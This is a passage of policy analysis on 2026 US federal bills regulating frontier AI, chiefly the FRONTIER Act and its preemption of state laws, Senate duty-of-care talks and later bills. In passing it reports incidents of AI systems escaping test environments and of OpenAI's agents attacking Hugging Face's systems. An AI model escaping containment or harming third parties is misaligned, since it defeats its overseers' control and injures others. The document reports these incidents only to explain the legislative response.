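The value of federal capacity also depends on who runs it. CAISI would have answered to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thought the legal powers might still be worth having in place for when political pressure grew. State attorneys general could have enforced the statute in the meantime, but they could not have written the minimum quality rules that made the statute better than SB 53.

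Under the draft's sunset clause, states would have regained their powers after three years, but the transparency and audit sections would have expired then too. With the first audits due a year after enactment, developers would have faced only about five rounds. The provisions might have expired just as CAISI was becoming competent. Those few years could also have been the most important ones for regulation, so Bullock worried more about the laws states would pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about existing ones.

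### Bullock's verdict and prediction

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI publicly proposed so far, but "net-negative" as written. He feared that Congress would lock in a decent set of rules for 2026 and then fail to improve them as models became more dangerous. States had found it much easier to pass AI laws, but they would be unable to act. He also thought the trade made little political sense, because the draft threatened child-safety laws that powerful groups cared about and gave those groups no child-safety rules in return.

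He asked the sponsors to narrow the clause and strengthen the federal rules. He did not want safety groups simply to reject the bill, and told critics to help improve it or offer a serious alternative.

Bullock also predicted that if the sponsors could show that the clause reached only the three state frontier laws and future laws like them, "an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" would probably support the bill or stay neutral. He expected many child-safety advocates to do the same. He called such a one-to-one trade "a very reasonable compromise".

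Steinhauser's test supports the prediction, since with a narrow preemption clause the draft would have protected roughly as much as it preempted. ARI's objection to a federal ceiling does not support it, because even a law that protected as much as it preempted would have stopped states from tightening their rules on frontier developers for three years.

The prediction therefore depends partly on what counts as a law like SB 53. If Congress preempted only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, a state could still ban unreasonably risky releases, and safety groups would give up little. If it preempted every state law on catastrophic risk, the groups would give up any chance of getting the substantive rules they most wanted from the states, in exchange for a federal law that did not contain any. Obernolte and Trahan tested the prediction that July when they narrowed the clause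 in the FRONTIER Act.

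## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026: narrower preemption and a divided response

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing their draft. They kept the core provisions on frontier AI and dropped most of the rest, including the sections on jobs and research. They limited preemption to three subjects but made it permanent. Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill without saying whether they accepted its preemption clause. ARI welcomed some of the changes and asked for several more.

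In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office named four cosponsors, two from each party. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

### What changed after June

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Rules "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
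| Start of preemption | Enactment | Enactment |
| End of preemption | Three years later | None |
| Outside audits | Licensed auditor for every large developer | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed review of safeguards for very large ones |
| Most incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal law | No protection |
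| Power to halt a model | No clear power | Commerce Secretary can suspend training, release or internal use |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new under secretary, with no budget |

The June draft would have required licensed auditors to judge both whether a large developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs. Large developers, meaning those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow their frameworks. The auditor needs relevant expertise but not a license. This requirement closely resembles the one in Illinois's law.

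Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also have a licensed organization judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute estimates in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* that roughly five companies meet both thresholds. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation notes that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it has any revenue, and so avoid this review. He wants Congress to cover any company that meets either threshold.

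Parshall was pleased that the bill's basic duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue, because the June draft would have exempted Safe Superintelligence. The improvement is smaller than he suggests. The company would have to report incidents if it trained a frontier model, but developers must publish a report on a model only when they deploy it, and Safe Superintelligence sells nothing.

The bill's definition of an incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. Parshall reads this as covering a model that escapes from a test environment, but he wants Congress to define "loss of control" so that companies cannot dispute it. The bill also weakens state law on false statements. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the bill's general ban covers only knowing falsehoods in the reports on new models. A company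 could misdescribe its safeguards in its framework without violating that ban.

### The new preemption clause

The text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan provides that "no State or political subdivision of a State may adopt or enforce any law" or other requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". There are three such areas:

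- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- outside audits and assessments of that work, including any state approval or registration that a company needs before training or releasing a model;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The phrase "new substantive obligations" also appears in Dean Ball's 2025 draft, but Ball applied it to pricing, discrimination and mental health as well as disclosure. The FRONTIER Act leaves those other subjects to the states. It also expressly protects state laws that shield minors from harm by AI, with no exception for laws that affect training. A state could therefore fine a company whose chatbot encourages children to hurt themselves, even if the company had to retrain the model to comply. The June draft had left it unclear whether states could do this.

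The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. But King describes the bill as overriding "new" state rules, which could mean only those passed after Congress acts. That reading would leave SB 53 in force. A court would more likely side with the sponsors, since the clause also forbids states to *enforce* such rules, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the three laws in the statute.

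A state could probably still ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025, because such a ban would not require a company to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident. However, the bill protects state rules on the use of AI only if they put no substantive obligations on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". That condition limits an exception and does not itself override state law, but a company would cite it as evidence that Congress did not want states to regulate releases.

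Enforcing the ban would also be harder, because the state could no longer require developers to report their test results. Its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and audits, but the state's knowledge of a model's dangers would depend largely on what federal law required.

### The power to stop a model

In a November 2025 memo, ARI asked for federal experts with legal authority to act on an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act gives that authority to the Commerce Secretary.

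If a licensed reviewer finds that a very large developer's newest model poses an imminent danger, for example because it could help a novice make a biological weapon, the reviewer must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order restricting the model for up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.

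The company has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must then make written findings and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with new findings. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but during the provisional stage it can raise only constitutional claims there. It could therefore lose several weeks of sales to a mistaken order before a judge considered the evidence. The word "imminent" may also limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue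 that the chance exists today even if the disaster is years away.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force in June, the Commerce Department could not have cited that risk to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials could still have imposed them by citing a different danger, such as espionage.

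Parshall notes that only the reviewers of the largest developers must alert the Secretary. Smaller frontier developers report incidents to the under secretary, who does not have to pass the reports on. The Secretary does not have to act on any warning.

### What would bind a developer, and when

In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private market for judging companies' safety efforts "will take years to set up".

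The effect is easiest to see with dates. Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the day New York's law and most of Illinois's are due to take effect. The state rules on the three subjects would fall that day. A very large developer would then face federal duties on this schedule:

| Date | Federal duty that begins | State rules it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Publish a report with each new model; alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives | Similar duties, replaced without a gap |
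| June 30, 2027, if the regulator is on time | Report other incidents within 72 hours; begin sending summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports and summaries, lost six months earlier |
| January 1, 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor; register | California's and New York's framework duties, lost a year earlier; Illinois's framework and audit duties, due to start that day |
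| January 1, 2029, if the first reviewer gets a license on January 1, 2028 | Hire a licensed reviewer of safeguards | None |
| About July 1, 2029 | First review of whether safeguards are adequate | None |

Carson was right that the licensed reviews would start slowly. The regulator has 180 days to write licensing rules but no deadline for granting the first license. After that license is granted, a company has a year to hire a reviewer. If licensing took until 2029, the first review might not arrive until the middle of 2030.

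But no state requires such a review, so the delay alone would not leave the public less protected than it is now. The more serious gap is in 2027, when no law would require a developer to publish a safety framework or follow one it had already published. For the first six months, no law would require it to report most incidents either. California might also lose the power to fine a company that broke its framework in 2026, because the bill bars states from enforcing the old rules.

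Companies would probably leave their frameworks online, but they could abandon a costly promise without risking a fine under SB 53. The next year could matter a great deal if models keep improving quickly. General laws would still apply, including the unfair-competition and public nuisance laws under which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026.

The gap could also last longer than the table suggests. Developers would submit their 72-hour reports through a system that the under secretary must build, so a delay in building it would delay the reports. Congress would be giving this work to an office that does not yet exist and has no budget beyond registration fees. The Commerce Department missed deadlines under Trump's December 2025 order, so this system may be late too.

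Congress could fix most of this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Companies would have little reason to resist, since they already comply with SB 53 and the federal duties resemble it. The legislators who drafted the state laws would have little reason to object either.

### State rules for patients and consumers

Carson also warned that drafting problems might extend the clause beyond catastrophic risk to state laws that protect patients and consumers. ARI did not identify the problematic wording, but the passage on incident reports supports the concern. The other two areas cover only disclosures and audits related to catastrophic risk, while this passage covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the "material failure of a safety mitigation", with no such limit.

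A state might require companies that sell diagnostic AI to tell its health department when a model misses signs of a stroke because a safety check failed. The exception for generally applicable laws would not cover this rule, because it applies specifically to AI developers. The state could still require hospitals to report the failure, because the bill protects rules on those who use AI. But a hospital might see only one of forty missed strokes that the developer could see across the country.

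Federal law would not fill this gap, since the new federal incident reports cover only frontier models. A diagnostic model would probably need far less computing power than those. The state could argue that the section's title refers to "frontier AI" and that the sponsors meant to cover only catastrophic risk. The state might well win, but ARI is right that Congress should not leave the question to a judge. Adding "catastrophic" before "safety or security incidents" would solve most of the problem.

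### A permanent ban

Carson complained that the lack of a sunset would be "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". This exaggerates the clause's breadth, since states could still make AI laws on most subjects. The objection is stronger for the three subjects that states would lose, because the federal rules on them could become outdated.

The bill covers frontier models, which it defines as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and lets the under secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with half as much computing power, those models will fall outside the federal rules. Yet the preemption clause covers disclosures about catastrophic risk from any AI model. No state could require the developer of a model below the threshold to publish its safeguards, and only Congress could change that.

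King and Parshall both want the regulator to be able to lower the threshold. King also suggests covering any model that scores high enough on approved tests of dangerous capabilities. Either change would weaken the case for a sunset, but some case would remain because the regulator might not use its power.

Making preemption permanent also worsens a problem that Parshall found in the June draft. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules but left preemption in place, states would be barred from filling the gap, and that bar would now last indefinitely rather than for three years.

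Congress could let only preemption expire, so that states regained their powers while the federal rules continued. The June sunset would have ended the federal rules too. Companies would lose some certainty, but they would know the date in advance.

### Who decides on a release

ARI's remaining objection to the regulatory scheme was that developers would still weigh the costs and benefits themselves when deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Carson thought it "worthy of serious debate" whether companies with a strong incentive to release risky models should make that judgment. He credited the bill with letting the government stop a deployment afterwards.

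The objection is accurate because no developer would need approval before a release. A licensed reviewer would judge the largest companies' safeguards, but reports could be six months apart. Other frontier developers would not face that review.

Under the bill, if a reviewer concludes that a company's safeguards are inadequate but that disaster is not imminent, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the reviewer's recommendations. The reviewer then has a week to say whether that is enough, and the company must send the opinion to the under secretary. If the reviewer finds the response inadequate, the bill sets no clear penalty for leaving the model on sale.

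The under secretary could order another review, or try to write a rule requiring corrective action. The bill requires the licensing rules to include "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that phrase refers to the developers or to their reviewers. After reading the June draft, Bullock had asked Congress to make this duty explicit. The bill requires more paperwork from a company that ignores a bad review and now gives the government an emergency power for the worst cases, but it doesn't resolve what happens in ordinary cases.

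ARI also noted that the sponsors had dropped whistleblower protections. It slightly overstated the problem when it said whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, because any member of the public could confidentially report an incident to the under secretary. But, as Parshall observes, the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, because they fall outside the three preempted subjects. That helps workers in California more than those in states without such a law.

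### The groups that moved

Less than a week after the bill was introduced, Lori Trahan's office collected praise from researchers and advocates in *What They're Saying*. The sponsor chose the quotations, so they are poor evidence of how opinion was divided, though several include reservations.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction" and "meaningfully better" than the June draft, but said important issues remained. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date", though not perfect. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing and would see demand for its expertise under the bill, also called it the strongest federal proposal. But like ARI, it asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

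Bullock praised the FRONTIER Act more strongly than the others did, calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. Anton Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for".

On August 3, Knapp explained his position more fully in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026). He argued that preemption was divisive and might derail legislation the country needed. The article suggests that he would rather pass the federal rules without preemption. He dismissed worries about a patchwork of state laws, called preemption a losing issue with voters, and wanted Congress to concentrate on "the governance measures that attract broader support". His statement that a framework "should be judged on whether it improves oversight of advanced AI systems" could, taken alone, mean that safety advocates should accept preemption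 to get the bill passed.

The clearest change came from Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose main concern is not catastrophic risk. It had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad. In August, Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" for managing frontier risks. *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office, attributes the change to the narrower clause. That is again the sponsor's account, but it fits the group's earlier objection.

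Neither ARI nor FLI appears in Trahan's July collection. FLI's earlier statements suggest the bill would only partly satisfy it. Michael Kleinman had asked for strong federal safety standards and "meaningful guardrails". The FRONTIER Act has guardrails, including the emergency power, but no standard that a model must meet before release. It is unclear whether FLI would consider that enough.

### How well Bullock's prediction held up

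Bullock had predicted that narrow preemption would lead most safety advocates to support the bill or stay neutral, and the response mostly matched his prediction. Encode, which had campaigned against the June clause, offered to help improve the bill. Even ARI, which had called the June restrictions on states "a generational mistake", did not use its statement to urge Congress to reject the bill. It said it looked forward to the sponsors' continued work on it.

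It is hard to tell from the response how much the narrower preemption clause mattered, however, because the sponsors also added the power to halt a model and shortened the deadline for incident reports. The Hugging Face attack had meanwhile made federal oversight look more urgent, and Leicht cited "the past few weeks" in explaining his support. Some of the groups might have viewed a stronger bill more favorably that July even if its preemption clause had stayed broad. But Nat Purser of AVERI specifically cited the narrower clause, along with the auditing provisions, as a reason for confidence.

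The clause also falls short of the one-to-one trade Bullock described, because it would remove state duties before the federal ones began and its passage on incidents covers more than frontier risk. The objections from ARI and AVERI about timing therefore fit his prediction, since both groups wanted a closer match between what states lose and what the public gains. ARI's demand for a sunset goes further, because even a perfectly matched federal law would not meet that demand if preemption never expired.

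The demand for substantive safety rules looks less firm. Encode and the Alliance praised a bill that would let a company release a model before anyone outside the company had judged its safeguards. Carson raised that problem and asked for a debate about it, but he called the immediate loss of state laws a "serious hole" in oversight. These groups may have considered outside review and an emergency brake close enough to a safety standard.

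Praising a newly introduced bill commits a group to little, though. The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees, so no group had to choose between the bill as written and no federal law. Calvin and Carson could welcome the improvements, keep asking for more, and leave open what they would do if the sponsors refused.

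## The Senate talks and the bills of late 2026: binding federal rules with and without preemption

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would have required AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. This was the first preemption proposal from Congress with a substantive safety rule, because the FRONTIER Act of July had left each company to judge whether its model was safe enough to release. The talks stalled within the month. By early December other members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would not preempt stronger state laws.

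### A duty of care in exchange for state laws

The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text. Aides and a lobbyist described the draft to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report. It had three main parts:

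- Developers of the most capable models would owe a "duty of care", meaning that they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The federal government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the chance that someone uses AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

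Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products.

The duty of care comes from negligence law. Someone who owes it must take the precautions a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm. Courts usually apply this test after an accident, but under the Senate draft an official could apply it before anyone was hurt.

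A developer can probably comply with SB 53 even if its published safety framework admits that it never tests for biological risk. Under a duty of care, the secretary could ask the company why skipping these tests is reasonable, and the company would have no good answer, because its competitors run them and they cost little compared with an epidemic.

A careful developer would be harder to judge. Suppose its filters block 99 of every 100 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. A stricter filter would block half of the requests that still get through, but would also refuse many ordinary questions from biologists. Reuters could not determine what the negotiators meant by "reasonable", and the company might not find out whether it had to use the stricter filter until officials or judges had ruled on its case.

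This offer came closer than any earlier one to what safety groups had said they wanted in return for giving up state authority. No state law then in force required a frontier developer to take reasonable care, to let a government test its models, or to let an official stop a release. Groups had to take the draft seriously if they had offered to discuss targeted preemption, as ARI's Brad Carson did in 2025, or had asked for strong federal standards, as FLI did.

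### Which state laws would have gone

The draft would probably have overridden much of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, since they deal with the risks the aides described, but how much depends on the wording. Cruz said he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while the state laws also cover cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. If Congress had preempted only state rules on weapons, a California developer would still have had to publish a safety framework for the other dangers. If it had preempted state rules on every catastrophic risk but imposed duties only for weapons, the public would have lost protection against the kind of incident that had just happened at Hugging Face.

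The FRONTIER Act preempted certain kinds of duty, which probably left states free to ban unreasonably risky releases. The Senate draft, as the aides described it, would instead have preempted laws according to the risk they address, so a state could not have banned a release for posing an unreasonable risk of biological weapons. States would have given up more authority than under the FRONTIER Act, and the loss would have been permanent unless Congress added a sunset, which none of the aides mentioned.

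### What divided the negotiators

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological and nuclear weapons. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, already had a bill that would set up a testing program in the Energy Department.

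Cantwell was not one of the negotiators, but her committee would have had to approve the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she opposed both a light-touch approach and preemption in return for a weak federal standard. Her position was close to the safety groups' original condition. Some Republicans wanted the industry to act first. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said it should work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could "codify some of" the results.

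The strength of the blocking power was also unsettled. If a company can go to court immediately, it may keep selling a dangerous model while judges deliberate, but if it must wait, it may lose months of revenue because of an official's mistake.

### The safety groups ask for both

On September 16, ARI, Encode, FLI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent Senate leaders a letter with 14 other organizations. The letter, published by ARI (2026), set out what the signers called the minimum they expected of a federal law on frontier AI:

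1. The government, "not AI companies", sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models before companies deploy them, whether to the public or internally.
3. Federal law is a floor, and states keep the right to add to it.

The signers added that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Their third demand goes further and rules out preemption even in exchange for stronger federal standards. The Senate draft might have met the first demand, depending on who decided what counted as reasonable care, and the government auditors might have met the second. The draft's override of state laws would have violated the third.

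ARI had therefore moved some way from Carson's 2025 offer. The letter was also firmer than Encode's position in July, when the group praised the FRONTIER Act, a bill that overrode state laws and set no binding safety standard. The change may be tactical, since the senators had not published a text and the groups had little reason to concede preemption before seeing what they would get for it. They did not ask senators to vote against a bill that fell short of their requests. A summer of serious incidents had also given them reason to ask for more.

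The coalition's 2025 letters had barely mentioned severe risks, but in this one Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies stated that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Anton Leicht had expected such allies not to fight for frontier rules. The letter suggests he underestimated them, though signing a letter is much easier than holding out for a clause in a final negotiation.

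### How the talks stalled

The talks lost momentum within a week. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 16, the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

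Pressure to act was unusually strong. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within a few years. AI stocks fell after the heads of some of the largest companies called for slower development. But President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, said of the companies, "They can self-police." Overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of both chambers, and the House planned to sit for only one week before the election.

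Cruz and Klobuchar said on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The reported disagreements were about testing and the bill's strength, and preemption was a secondary issue for Cantwell, so the safety groups' letter probably did not decide the outcome.

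Other AI bills were also stuck. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, October 1, 2026).

That month Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Many safety advocates also criticized the draft, which is further evidence against the charge that they are a front for Anthropic.

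The Senate negotiators seem to have produced nothing since. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed the serious frontier proposals before Congress on December 4 and included none from the negotiators.

### Three proposals that spare state laws

Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). The same day, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They released a discussion draft in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act that same week.

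| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, a Republican |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
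| Binding federal safety rule | None | No release without approval | Models must meet government standards |
| Power to block a release | Yes | Yes | Yes, held by the commerce secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The choice between private and government testers repeats the Senate dispute. Private auditors can hire quickly and pay well, but they depend on fees from the developers they test. Government evaluators don't, but they answer to an administration that may not want them to find problems.

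The bills would handle a serious but not urgent danger differently. Suppose testers find that a new model could help an amateur shut down a city's water supply, but nobody is known to be planning this. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the developer would have broken no federal safety standard, and the government would have to decide whether to use its blocking power, which in the July version covered only imminent dangers. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, a model that failed the government's standard could not be used, even inside the company that built it.

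Hashim and colleagues point out that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. A statute would give companies a known procedure, which the administration's improvised approach did not. The safety benefit would depend on what developers had to show to get approval, and would be small if every applicant were approved.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In an ordinary negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The bill could remove that requirement if Congress wrote it to hold developers liable whether or not they were careless. Hashim and colleagues mention no similar liability rule in the other two bills.

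The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that directly addresses the speed of AI development. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors without people. No state frontier law does anything comparable. The effect of the limits would depend largely on whether CAISI or the companies set them, since a company could choose a generous limit for itself.

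The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other provisions would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. That is a long time in AI, but state laws would stay in force in the meantime. The July FRONTIER Act's timing was worse, because it would have removed state duties months before the federal ones began. Hashim and colleagues give no start dates for the revised FRONTIER Act or the MONITOR Act.

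### Preemption gone, standards still missing

Trahan's revision addresses the safety groups' complaint about state authority but not the one about weak federal rules. In July the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) had defended the bill's override of state law by saying it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". Trahan has now dropped the override, but her bill still sets no federal safety standard that models must meet. The Senate draft would have imposed a binding duty but taken authority from the states.

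The revised FRONTIER Act would add federal audits and a power to block releases, and California could still go further, so a group that mainly wants to protect state laws has little reason to oppose it. The bill offers much less to a group that mainly wants companies to meet a standard of safety. Such a group might still support it, since a weak federal floor does no direct harm to stronger state laws. The political risk is that members of Congress who had voted for one frontier AI law might feel no need to pass another. Trahan has said her legislation should "just be the start".

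No safety group appears to have endorsed any of the three proposals by December 4. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes only the three sponsors, whereas Trahan had collected praise from advocates for her July bill. The September letter is the best guide to the groups' likely positions. The SAFE AI Act meets all three of the letter's demands, at least in outline. The MONITOR Act would too if the government set the standard for approval. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the demands for outside evaluation and for a floor, but not the demand for government-set standards, which the signers stressed most.

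### Why preemption disappeared

Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The summer's incidents, the midterm elections and the campaign against preemption are plausible causes of the shift.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cite the incidents. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer said recent incidents showed the urgency of the task. The incidents explain why the new bills are strict, but they do not explain well why the bills spare state laws, because other lawmakers knew about the incidents and kept preemption. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which overrides state laws, just after the Hugging Face attack, and the Senate negotiators were still planning an override in September.

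The elections fit the timing better. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and Trahan published her revision 16 days later. Preemption had been part of her bargain with Obernolte, her Republican partner on the earlier version, and she needed him less once her party was about to control the House. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. The evidence is circumstantial because neither has publicly tied the change to the election result. The elections also don't explain the position of Maloy, a Republican who wants, for a long-standing conservative reason, to leave "room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

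There are also signs that the groups' campaigning had an effect. In September Roll Call reported that preemption had made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. ARI had run petitions and advertisements in Trahan's state before the June draft, and it again called the override controversial in July, after she had narrowed it. But the June draft had many other opponents, and unions or fellow Democrats may have influenced its Democratic sponsor more. Preemption also had not turned her whole party against the bill. On September 14 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

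Most likely, opponents of preemption, including safety groups, had made supporting it politically damaging for Democrats, and the election let Democrats drop it. Sponsors can also easily leave preemption out of a bill that is not about to pass. Proposals still pending when the new Congress convenes will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Republicans could then demand preemption in exchange for their support, since a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and could face Trump's veto.

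### The patchwork under a federal floor

The White House and much of the industry want one national set of rules, which a federal floor does not provide. In their view, the three new proposals make matters worse because they create a demanding federal system and still let every state add its own rules.

The objection is strongest against the strictest bills, because the better the federal review, the harder it is to justify letting one state overrule it. Government evaluators might spend months inside a company and conclude that its model meets the federal standard. Under the SAFE AI Act's floor, a single large state could still decide that the model was too dangerous and ban its release there. A company can send California an extra report at modest cost, but it cannot easily withdraw from the state, so it might have to change the model for the whole country.

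This problem is hypothetical for now, because no state has a release rule for frontier models. The three state frontier laws also let developers meet some or all of their duties by following a federal standard that the state accepts, so a good federal law could remove much of the duplication without overriding state laws. Companies would still have no assurance about what states might pass next, and that assurance is most of what they want from preemption.

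Dropping preemption may therefore lose the bills votes. AI companies have less reason to support a federal law that replaces no state rules, although some, such as OpenAI, may support one anyway. The White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so Congress would be asking companies for something they already have to arrange. But so far Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals.
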